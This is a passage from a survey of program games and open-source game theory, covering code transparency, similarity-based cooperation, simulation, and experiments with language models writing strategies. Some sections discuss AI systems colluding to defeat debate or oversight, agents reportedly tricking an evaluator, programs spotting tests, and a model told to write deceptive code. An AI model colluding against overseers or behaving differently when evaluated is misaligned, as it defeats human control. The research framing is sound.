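An agent must also be able to tell whether its environment is secure. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested this with ten language models acting for inventors, and scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the invention it disclosed. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described an insecure environment and 0.45 when it claimed a secure one. A technical check that confirmed the claim raised the average only to 0.47, and three models disclosed less than they had on the claim alone. When the check failed, all ten disclosed less than they had on the claim alone, and the average fell to 0.09. The models thus responded much more consistently to signs of danger than to evidence of safety, although the environment and the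 checks were simulated, and disclosure is only an indirect measure of what a model believes about its security.

### Incomplete evidence and other routes to agreement

The theorem also assumes that a player cannot disclose a false type. In practice, a player can still mislead with genuine evidence by disclosing it selectively. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and choose which results to show. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender could benefit from selecting results, no equilibrium gives the sender the payoff from full commitment. A program that discloses test results would raise the same doubt unless its opponent could verify that it had disclosed all of them.

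Commitment may not be necessary at all. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers a sender whose opponent, on learning her type, would leave her with only the least she would accept, as Country 1 does when it offers a strong Country 2 exactly 60. Under some further assumptions, voluntary disclosure can achieve almost exactly the same payoffs as a scheme she commits to in advance. But voluntary disclosure also has equilibria in which she does worse than if she had no evidence to disclose.

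In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) object that revealing source code may be impractical and that different players' commitment devices may be incompatible. In their alternative, each agent proposes an action, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. The proposals become binding only if everyone commits. The agents learn when to propose and commit without reading each other's code. However, they all observe the same state of the world, so the method does not solve the problem of private information.

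## Programs that see only part of each other

CliqueBot needs the opponent's exact text, DUPOC needs code it can prove things about, and εGroundedFairBot needs at least a copy it can run. Real agents seldom offer each other any of these. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) describe full transparency as rare and partial transparency as common. They also point out that if two neural networks read each other, at least one must take as input a network with at least as many parameters as it has, but successful models are usually far larger than their inputs.

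A player who does receive the full code still needs assurance that this code will choose the action.

### Is the code shown the code that runs?

Suppose Player 1 submits CliqueBot, and Player 2 shows it the text of CliqueBot but lets DefectBot choose the action. Player 1 cooperates and gets 0, while Player 2 gets 4. The formal model rules this out because the same computer shows the texts and runs them. Outside the model, somebody has to make sure that the program each player shows is the one that runs.

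Duclaux and colleagues say a player has undetectable deviations if they can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. They prove that if both players can do this, the outcomes of the program game's pure equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. A program can react only to what it observes, so a player who secretly switches to defection gains a point, as in the original table, without changing the opponent's action.

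Testing a program without reading its code shows only how it acts on the test inputs, and its owner can still change how it acts on all the others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests deter defection only if the program cannot tell a test from the real interaction. They note that AI systems raise the same concern when they recognise that someone is evaluating them.

A smart contract gives stronger assurance because its code sits on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. These computers all run the code and compare the results, so the owner cannot secretly run something else. Two players could pay deposits into contracts that read each other and then divide the money. But the guarantee covers only what the contracts control, so in a dispute over territory, they could not stop a country from sending its army. A contract may also let its owner replace part of the code later,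 and it cannot check whether information from outside the ledger is true.

Running a large neural network this way would take a great deal of computing power, because every computer repeats the calculation. The contract would have to accept the output of a network run elsewhere, which brings back the original question. Programs like εGroundedFairBot also need random draws that the opponent cannot predict, and these are hard to produce when everyone must be able to repeat the calculation.

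An audit can cover larger systems. An independent inspector examines the code and the machine, then publishes a digital fingerprint of the code, a short number that changes if anyone alters the text. The other players must trust the inspector, and the inspection describes the system only on the day it took place, so someone has to keep checking that the machine still runs code with the same fingerprint. Secure hardware, which Stephenson and colleagues propose for selling inventions, can report the fingerprint of the code it loads, but then the players have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. For a neural network, a matching fingerprint shows only which network is running, and it may still be too hard to prove how that network will act.

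### One number instead of the whole text

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show that players can cooperate with much less information. In their model, each player submits a policy that observes a single number, which measures how different the two players' policies are, and then chooses an action, possibly at random. The number could come from a mediator who wants the players to cooperate. Agents might also get similar information by seeing that the same code base produced both of them.

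The simplest policies for the Prisoner's Dilemma consist of a threshold θ. Such a policy cooperates if the difference it perceives is at most θ, and otherwise defects. Each player perceives

|θ₁ − θ₂| + *Z*,

where *Z* is a random error between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and a separate draw for each player.

Suppose both players submit a threshold of 1. The true difference is 0, so neither perceives a difference above 1. Both cooperate, and each gets 3. Now let Player 1 lower the threshold to 1 − *x*, with *x* at most 1/2. The true difference becomes *x*. Player 1 cooperates if *x* + *Z* is at most 1 − *x*, which has probability 1 − 2*x*. Player 2 cooperates if *x* + *Z* is at most 1, which has probability 1 − *x*. The payoff formula gives Player 1

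1 + 3(1 − *x*) − (1 − 2*x*) = 3 − *x*.

Player 1 defects more often, but Player 2 reacts strongly enough to make this a loss. The table shows other choices by Player 1 when Player 2's threshold is 1:

| Player 1's threshold | Player 1 cooperates with probability | Player 2 cooperates with probability | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
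| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Any other pair of equal thresholds θ above 0 and up to 1 is also an equilibrium, in which both players cooperate with probability θ and get 1 + 2θ. If both thresholds are 0 or lower, the players always defect, which is also an equilibrium. The players therefore still have to coordinate, but a small mismatch lowers their payoffs less than it would with CliqueBot. Thresholds of 1 and 0.9 give each player 3 points or slightly less, whereas two CliqueBots that differ by one space get 1 each.

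The distribution of the error matters here but its size does not, because players can respond to errors ten times as large with thresholds ten times as high. If errors have no upper limit, as in a normal distribution, copies sometimes look very different, and no equilibrium guarantees cooperation. In a version of the game where mutual cooperation is worth 2 and defecting alone is worth 3, players can cooperate at most half the time if errors are normally distributed.

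A player might also tamper with the signal. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues consider players who try to make the other side perceive a difference of 0, assuming that the other side never notices a failed attempt. If attempts succeed with probability *m*, a player who always defects against an opponent with a threshold of 1 earns 4 with probability *m* and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3*m*. This beats cooperating if *m* is above 2/3.

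### Which agreements a signal can support

The main theorem is another folk theorem. For any pair of strategies that gives each player more than their minimax payoff, some measure of difference makes the pair an equilibrium outcome. The proof uses a measure that equals 0 if both players submit the agreed policies and 1 otherwise. Each policy plays its part of the agreement when it observes 0 and punishes the opponent when it observes 1. The measure therefore does the comparison that CliqueBot does in its own code.

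Such a measure need not match the ordinary meaning of similarity. For example, in one agreement Player 1 cooperates half the time and Player 2 always cooperates, for payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5. The measure must assign a difference of 0 to these two policies, but a difference of 1 if both players submit the same one of them. The theorem therefore shows that a single number can carry enough information, but not that a natural measure of similarity would.

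A second theorem gets a more specific result by restricting both the measure and the game. The measure must treat both players alike and rate copies as at least as similar as any other pair. A player must also be able to adopt any strategy while looking as different as possible, so that a high difference reading gives no information about what the player will do. The game must be symmetric, with additively separable payoffs, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. Roughly, a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

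In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this result removes the bargaining over uneven splits that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. But the result can fail when one player reads the signal less accurately than the other. Suppose Player 1 reads it perfectly, while Player 2 mistakes a copy for a stranger 10% of the time. Player 2 then defects in 10% of games and gets 3.1 on average, while Player 1 always cooperates and gets 2.7. Player 1 would get at most 1 by switching, so the less informed player keeps the advantage. The result also fails if two cooperators must then play a game like Chicken, because similarity does not settle which of them swerves.

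### Networks that cooperate with their own kind

To test whether neural networks can learn such policies, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues designed a Prisoner's Dilemma in which even cooperating is hard to learn. Each action is a function that turns ten numbers into three. One fixed function counts as full cooperation and another as full defection, and a player's action can lie anywhere between or around them. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. If one fully defects while the other fully cooperates, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −6.

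Each policy is a network with about 9,000 parameters. It receives the ten numbers and the perceived difference between the two networks, which is the average distance between their outputs on a set of test inputs, plus a small random error.

Each network first trained separately to do well against a copy of itself and against networks with random parameters. This taught it to cooperate with copies and to defect as its opponent became less similar to it. The two networks then trained against each other, each in turn improving its payoff against the other's current policy.

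Of 28 runs, 26 ended in a partially cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average. In 26 control runs without the first stage, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26.

To check that the successful runs had reached an equilibrium, the researchers made 10,000 small random changes to each network. In all but one run, none of the changes improved a network's payoff against its opponent. In the remaining run, three did. The test covers only small changes, so a very different network might still do better.

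The experiments show that training can preserve some existing cooperation, but not that it will create cooperation. A policy that rewards similarity is useful only if the opponent's policy also rewards it, so randomly initialized networks gain nothing by learning one. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage of training, but less after the second. LOLA, a method in which each network takes the other's learning into account, sometimes produced cooperation without the first stage, but failed from some random starting points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also warn that training against random networks may not prepare a network for a competent opponent that defects.

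### Paying to simulate the other player

Transparency can also be one-sided. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn what it will do. In one example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble each earn $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000, including all her savings. Without simulation, Alice expects the assistant to defect and walks away, so both get nothing.

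Now Bobble shares enough code for Alice to simulate the assistant at a cost of $7,000. The model assumes that the assistant can't react to being simulated. If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save the money by trusting blindly. If she always trusted blindly, Bobble would defect. The cooperative equilibrium therefore has both players randomising:

- Bobble's assistant defects with probability 7%. Simulation then saves Alice an expected 7% of $100,000, exactly what it costs.
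- Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. By defecting, Bobble would get $150,000 one time in six, or $25,000 on average, the same as by cooperating.

When simulation costs $7,000, Alice's expected gain is $16,250 and Bobble's is $25,000. If the cost is *c* thousand dollars, Bobble defects with probability *c*%, so a lower cost makes it defect less often, but Alice still simulates five times in six. Her expected gain is 25 − 1.25*c* thousand dollars, which reaches zero at a cost of $20,000. At $7,000 there is also an equilibrium in which Alice expects Bobble to defect and walks away, so having the option to simulate does not guarantee that she will use it.

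Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off in a broad class of such trust games. In zero-sum games, it can benefit only the simulator. In the following game, the simulator loses:

| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1: Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for Player 2 whatever Player 1 does, so Player 1 chooses Down and gets 2, while Player 2 gets 1. But if Player 1 always simulates, Player 2 can choose Right, knowing that Player 1 will see this and reply with Up. Player 1 then gets 1 and Player 2 gets 2. Simulation lets Player 2 commit to an action, so Player 1 would prefer to be unable to simulate.

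Simulation can also hurt both players if the simulated player will cooperate only while its privacy is safe. In other games, the best outcome requires a simulation cost that is above zero but low enough that someone will still simulate.

In the model, a player who has simulated the other always chooses the best reply to what it saw. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits the results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to either action is to defect, so the simulator would learn nothing useful. εGroundedFairBot avoids this problem because its owner commits, before the game starts, to copying the simulated action.

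### From the opponent's program to a belief

Duclaux and colleagues put full transparency and complete ignorance into one model. For each program a player might submit, a transparency map specifies the opponent's belief about it, which is a list of possible programs with a probability for each. If the map always gives probability 1 to the actual program, the players have full transparency. If it gives the same belief whatever the player submits, the opponent learns nothing, and the players are playing the base game.

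In the experiments, a program that is unsure which opponent it faces works out how it would treat each program on the list. It cooperates if the ones it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, its caution level. Suppose DUPOC has a caution level of 80% and believes its opponent is another DUPOC with probability 50%, CooperateBot with 35% and DefectBot with 15%. It would cooperate with the first two, whose probabilities add up to 85%, so it cooperates. If the opponent is in fact DefectBot, DUPOC gets 0, so it can now be exploited.

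The researchers used the eight programs from their earlier simulations and two kinds of map. Both concentrate the belief on programs that resemble the actual one. The behavioural map counts the opponents against which two programs act differently. DUPOC and DefectBot, for example, differ against three of the eight. The syntactic map counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to its length.

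Duclaux and colleagues compared the maps by their transparency level *t*, the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Picking out one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no answers, so a signal with *t* = 0.5 gives as much information as one and a half answers on average. They varied *t* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and calculated every equilibrium at each level. They also ran simulations from random starting populations using replicator dynamics, a model in which programs that earn more than average become more common.

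For each caution level, the table gives the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists:

| Caution level | Behavioural map | Syntactic map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the simulations, every population at or above the same thresholds ended in full cooperation. With the behavioural map and a caution level of 0.8, for example, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at *t* = 0.47, but every population reached full cooperation at *t* = 0.48. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with the behavioural map, where they kept cycling among several programs, with mutual cooperation in about 20% of encounters.

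The jump is sudden partly because the programs are designed to either cooperate or defect on a given belief, so the payoffs stay the same until some probability crosses the caution level. A caution level of 1 requires full transparency because, without it, both maps give every program at least a small probability.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so the prediction of cooperation comes from the dynamics. The thresholds also depend on assuming that certain proofs exceed DUPOC's length limit. If those proofs do fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency. Duclaux and colleagues have no general proof that more transparency supports more cooperation.

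### When cooperation is collusion

So far, cooperation has mostly been the desired outcome, but Duclaux and colleagues study it because they want to prevent it in some settings. Several methods for keeping AI systems under control rely on one system challenging another. In debate, two systems argue against each other to help a human judge, and in oversight, one system checks another's work. If each system gains by reporting the other's faults, but both would rather have neither report than both report, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and their cooperation defeats the purpose of the method.

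As motivation, the paper cites reports on an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. According to these reports, agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others, apparently against their individual interests. The paper's experiments do not test whether transparency caused this behaviour.

If the results carry over to such systems, designers of an oversight method should limit what the systems can learn about each other. In the experiments, keeping transparency below the threshold prevented full cooperation in every run. But the threshold depends on the programs' caution, which a designer may not know. With the behavioural map, a signal that removes 40% of the uncertainty is too weak to allow full cooperation between programs with a caution level of 0.7, but more than enough for those with 0.6.

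The experiments include only the two players, with no judge, user or overseer who loses when they cooperate, and no reports that such a person could check. Calling the outcome collusion is therefore an interpretation of an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. A fuller test would have to model the third party and let it change the rewards or inspect the systems. Duclaux and colleagues expect the effect of transparency to appear in advanced language models, but acknowledge a large gap between those models and their eight small programs.

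Designers may also be unable to prevent the systems from getting information about each other. If a company has one copy of a model check another, each may be able to identify the other as a copy. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues conjecture that agents could cooperate merely by recognising that similar training produced them. Using unrelated models would weaken the evidence of similarity, but the checking system would still have to examine the other system's work, which may reveal how that system behaves.

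## Programs written by language models and strategies learned by networks

Almost every conditional program so far was written by someone who already knew its purpose. Language models can now read and write code, so researchers can test whether agents find conditional cooperation without being given CliqueBot or FairBot. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, describe their experiments as the first with language models in program games.

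### Predicting what a program will do

They began by testing whether models understand strategic code at all. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from Axelrod, a Python library, and ran each one for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Twelve models then read the code and predicted whether the strategy had cooperated in all ten rounds. In the hardest version of the test, random text replaced the names of all classes, functions and variables. The table gives the share of correct answers. (DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini always reason before they answer.)

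| Model | Original code, immediate answer | Original code, reasoning first | Renamed code, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (24B) | 40.2% | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 56.4% | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 59.8% | 83.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B) | 68.5% | 83.0% | 75.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.4% | 80.1% | 72.2% |
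| GPT-4.1 nano | 60.2% | 82.2% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.6% | 83.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| o4-mini | – | 87.6% | 84.2% |

The best models scored only a few points lower when the names were removed, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. They did worse on strategies that act at random.

The test is easier than the task a conditional cooperator faces. Both CooperateBot and tit for tat cooperate for ten rounds with a constant cooperator, so a correct answer doesn't distinguish between them. FairBot and PrudentBot have to determine how the opponent treats programs other than CooperateBot.

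Newer models have replaced most of those in the table. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5.

### Ten rewrites

In the main experiment, two copies of Kimi K2 wrote programs against each other in ten "meta-rounds". Each meta-round had the same steps:

1. Each model reads the results so far and the program that its opponent submitted in the previous meta-round.
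2. It describes a strategy in words and then turns the description into a Python function.
3. The two functions play the base game. Each receives the opponent's current code as text, along with the moves made so far.
4. The models see the payoffs and begin again.

The two base games were a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player who defects alone gets 5 instead of 4, and the Coin Game. The Coin Game takes place on a small grid with one red coin and one blue coin. A player gets a point for collecting either coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour. Cooperating means leaving the opponent's coins alone.

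The models received one of three instructions. Payoff maximisers were told only to raise their own score. Cooperative models had the same goal but were told to pursue it as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent. Deceptive models were allowed to mislead the opponent, including through how their code looked.

All three types generally earned most against cooperative models, which lost a little to the other two types. Deceptive models did not substantially outscore their opponents. In the Coin Game the payoff maximisers did best, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma the ranking depended on the pairing.

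Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had GPT-4o classify how each program responded to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative models mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied parts of the opponent's program. Deceptive models tried to exploit the opponent most often, and only they regularly used feints (programs designed to mislead). Payoff maximisers mixed attack and defence. Only 9.9% of the programs written after the first meta-round showed no reaction to the opponent's earlier code.

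An analysis of each function found, however, that the programs used the opponent's code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models ended up writing short programs similar to tit for tat, which need only the record of past moves. In the Coin Game, the programs grew more complicated but also relied less on the opponent's code.

One likely reason is that the language model doesn't run during the game. It can study the opponent's program from the last round, but the function it submits has to interpret the opponent's new program with ordinary Python tools, such as searching for words. There is also little need to interpret the new program in a ten-round game, because a player can punish a defection in the next round. The cooperation in these games therefore resembles ordinary reciprocity more than the one-shot program equilibria of Tennenholtz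 or Oesterheld.

### A program that was meant to deceive

One deceptive model, playing Blue in the Coin Game, noticed that Red's last program simply walked towards a coin by a fixed rule. It planned to predict Red's next step and to hide this ability behind a decoy function that looked like a simple greedy rule. The program it submitted works like this:

```
BlueProgram(board, opponent_text):
    for each move Blue can make:
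        reply = the move that Red's old rule would choose
        gap = Blue's points minus Red's points after both moves
    return the move with the largest gap
```

The decoy is missing from the function, so any reader can see the prediction step. GPT-4o classified feints using each model's private plan as well as its code, while the opponent had only the code. GPT-4o could therefore have classified a plan to deceive as a feint even if the finished program hid nothing.

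The function also never uses `opponent_text`. Its model of Red comes from the previous meta-round, so it is wrong if Red has since changed its rule. The function seems to pass the two coins to that model in the wrong order, so it predicts that Red will go for the blue coin first. The language model was told to maximise its own score, but the program it wrote maximises the gap between the two scores. The program therefore chooses Red's coin over its own, which lowers Red's score by 2 points without earning Blue anything extra.

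### Which instructions would spread

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful of the three types became more common. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative models and a population of deceptive models were both stable.

They call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. This is generous, because the simulation compares only three instructions given to one model, without searching for other programs that might do better. Duclaux and colleagues also used a fixed list of programs, and they put DUPOC on it themselves.

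### Did the prompts supply the answer?

In another experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar code without requiring an exact match. Ten pairs of independently written programs played 20 rounds each. They cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed a round of mutual cooperation.

CliqueBot would have failed to cooperate here because the programs' texts were different. But the prompt instructed the model to look for similarity, advised it to consider cooperating at first, and named tit for tat as a possible fallback. Two programs playing tit for tat without using each other's code would also have cooperated in every round. The result shows that the model can write a cooperative program on request, but not whether comparing code contributed to the cooperation.

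Training data raises a similar problem. Tit for tat is one of the best-known strategies in game theory, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that writing about such strategies may have shaped the programs. They included the Coin Game partly because it has no equally famous solution, and in that game payoff maximisers displaced the cooperative models. Prompts also affect ordinary games. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that language models tended to cooperate in two economic games, but that the results depended on the prompt, the context and the model.

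A one-shot program game would be a cleaner test, since no later round could reward reciprocity. It would also have a clear baseline, because Kundu and colleagues found that eight of nine models defected almost every time in a plain one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. If such models submitted programs that cooperated with each other and punished defectors, the ability to read code would be the obvious explanation.

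### Strategies in plain language

A program could also send the opponent's code to a language model and act on the reply. Glass (2026) argues in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that such a program would only be a wrapper around the model, and so removes it. Players instead submit strategies in plain English, and a language model applies them.

In Glass's game, one player decides alone whether to split 60 units equally or keep them all. Before deciding, that player sees the other's strategy. Payoffs grow with the logarithm of the amount, so sharing costs the giver 0.68 and is worth 3.43 to the recipient. Nine strategies met in both roles, each also playing against itself, with Claude Opus 4.6 making the decisions. The scores below follow from those decisions:

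| Strategy | Times it shared | Times others (or its copy) shared with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror: share with those who would share with me | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Coalition: share with cooperators, but not with those who support defectors | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry: treat others as they would treat an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator: share with those who follow norms of reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
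| Anti-exploiter: share with those who seem kind | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability: share if copies of the other strategy would cooperate | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence: share with those whose decisions depend on the recipient | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
| Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Never share | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

Every conditional strategy beat both unconditional ones. Coalition, like PrudentBot, punishes unconditional cooperators, so they can't replace conditional cooperators. Chivalry protects unconditional cooperators. Coalition and Chivalry don't share with each other.

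Mirror has the same circularity as FairBot, but no theorem determines what two Mirrors do, so Claude had to choose, and it chose sharing. Another model might choose differently, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also judged the same strategies in Glass. In a real encounter, each side would use its own interpreter, and the two might disagree about what a strategy requires.

The tournament tests whether a language model can apply conditional strategies, but not whether it would invent them. The ranking also depends on which strategies compete. For example, "Never share" does badly because only one of the nine strategies shares with it.

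### Parameters in place of code

Neural networks learn by adjusting numbers, usually in small steps that raise their payoff. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, adapt program games to this kind of learning. Each player chooses a list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed rule turns both players' parameters into a probability for each action. Their simplest rule for the Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player one parameter, θ₁ or θ₂:

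Player 1 cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂),
Player 2 cooperates with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's action depends on the other's parameter. When γ = 0, neither player reads the other's parameter.

Suppose both parameters are 0 and Player 1 raises θ₁ slightly. If this raises Player 1's own probability of cooperating by *x*, it raises Player 2's by γ*x*. With the payoffs used in the earlier sections, Player 1 loses *x* points and gains 3γ*x*, so a selfish learner moves towards cooperation if γ is above 1/3. Todorov and colleagues prove the general version. Let *R* be the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting alone and *S* for cooperating alone. If *R* + *T* − *P* − *S* is positive, the threshold is

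γ* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) / (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*).

They set *T* to 5, which makes the threshold 3/7. In simulations of four games, learners switched to cooperation close to the predicted values.

The threshold describes only the direction of the first steps of learning. Todorov and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium exists if players can randomise over their parameters, and that an equilibrium without randomising exists if each player's payoff is quasiconcave in their own parameters (roughly, it has a single peak). But learning may converge to a point that is not an equilibrium.

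They let the parameters range from −5 to 5. If both players choose 5, both almost always cooperate and get about 3. The table shows what happens when Player 1 switches to −5:

| Coupling γ | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | 4.96 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 82% | 3.94 |
| 1.5 | 92% | 8% | 0.31 |

Mutual cooperation at 5 is an equilibrium at γ = 1.5 but not at γ = 0.7, where the coupling is above the threshold but a player still gains by switching.

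The last row also shows how much the model assumes. At γ = 1.5, each player's parameter affects the other player's action more than it affects their own. Player 1 chooses the lowest possible parameter and still cooperates 92% of the time, because Player 2's parameter is high. In an ordinary program game, Player 1 could submit DefectBot and always defect. Here the rules make both players respond conditionally, and the players only have to learn to exploit this.

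Todorov and colleagues therefore also let the players learn the response itself, using a small neural network. When the network began with a coupling of 1.5, the players reached high payoffs. When it began with no dependence on either parameter, they did not reliably learn to cooperate, although the same network could represent cooperation.

### Learning that anticipates learning

Hutter (2020) had already run into the same obstacle in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*. Hutter's agents played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and adjusted their strategies after each game. They chose how often to simulate the opponent, how to act without simulating, and how to respond to a simulated cooperation or defection. They had to act without simulating at least one time in a thousand. The available strategies included εGroundedFairBot, which also sometimes acts without simulating.

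Agents that simply followed their own payoff always learned to defect. When Hutter started two of them close to εGroundedFairBot, they cooperated at first, but cooperation began to decay after a few hundred adjustments. An opponent that copies defections also copies accidental ones, so each agent gained slightly by becoming less conditional and more forgiving, which weakened the other's reason to cooperate. A critic of FairBot predicted the same drift in populations.

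The outcome changed when the agents used LOLA, in which each agent accounts for how its own strategy will change the opponent's next adjustment and so can learn to reward cooperation. Mutual cooperation became almost certain when the agents assumed that their opponent learned about three times as fast as it really did. Even with an accurate assumption, they averaged about 2.9 each on the payoff scale used here. Their strategies were similar to εGroundedFairBot, except that one agent often defected when it acted without looking and the other was more forgiving.

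In Hutter's paper, only the simple transparent learners fail to reach cooperation, although Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite it as showing that transparent learners in general fail. The successful learners needed to know the opponent's payoffs and how it learned, which is more than they could learn from a copy of its current program.

### Learning to use a commitment device

Zhu and colleagues give their agents a device that enforces joint plans, so the agents only have to learn what to propose and when to accept, rather than invent a conditional program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation. They rejected plans in which they would cooperate while the other agent defected, and they defected when there was no agreement.

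Each agent learns how its proposals affect the others' decisions to commit. In one version of the method, the agent has direct access to the others' decision rules during training, and in the other it estimates them from behaviour. Both versions reached cooperation, but the second went through larger swings first.

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with three others. Agents that learned independently ended up defecting against each other, but they had no commitment device, so this comparison is partly between different games rather than different methods. Agents that could agree on payments to each other also ended up defecting. A mediator trained to raise total payoffs came second, but it did worse under constraints meant to make its advice worth following.

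The method also outperformed the others in a game where two players move along a line and gain by advancing into each other's territory. In a public goods game with up to ten players, the agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals. For this game, Zhu and colleagues added a training penalty for proposals that leave any player worse off than no agreement would. The agents therefore do not learn to propose from self-interest alone, though they can still reject any proposal.

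### When the learners want different outcomes

Most of these experiments have one obvious cooperative outcome. Zhu and colleagues studied something closer to bargaining, a repeated game in which one player can give up 1 point so that the other gains 2. No deal within a single round benefits both players, but agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns. Taking turns is an easy compromise here because the game is symmetric.

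Hutter's test with Chicken is harder. Two simple learners ended with one player always swerving and the other never swerving. With LOLA, an agent could push its opponent into swerving. When mutual swerving gives each player 3 points, an agent that assumed its opponent learned three times as fast as it actually did scored 3.3, while an opponent with an accurate assumption scored about 1. Some successful agents gradually stopped simulating and committed to driving straight, much like the player who submits "always Slot 1" in the Scheduling Game.

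If both agents try this, they can crash. With a simplified version of the calculation, agents that assumed their opponents learned very fast each expected the other to give way, and both kept driving. Hutter's agents could choose how to respond to a simulated action, but they had no way to agree on what would happen if both refused to yield. A renegotiation program specifies what to do in that case, but none of these experiments tests whether a language model would write such a program or a network would learn to act like one.
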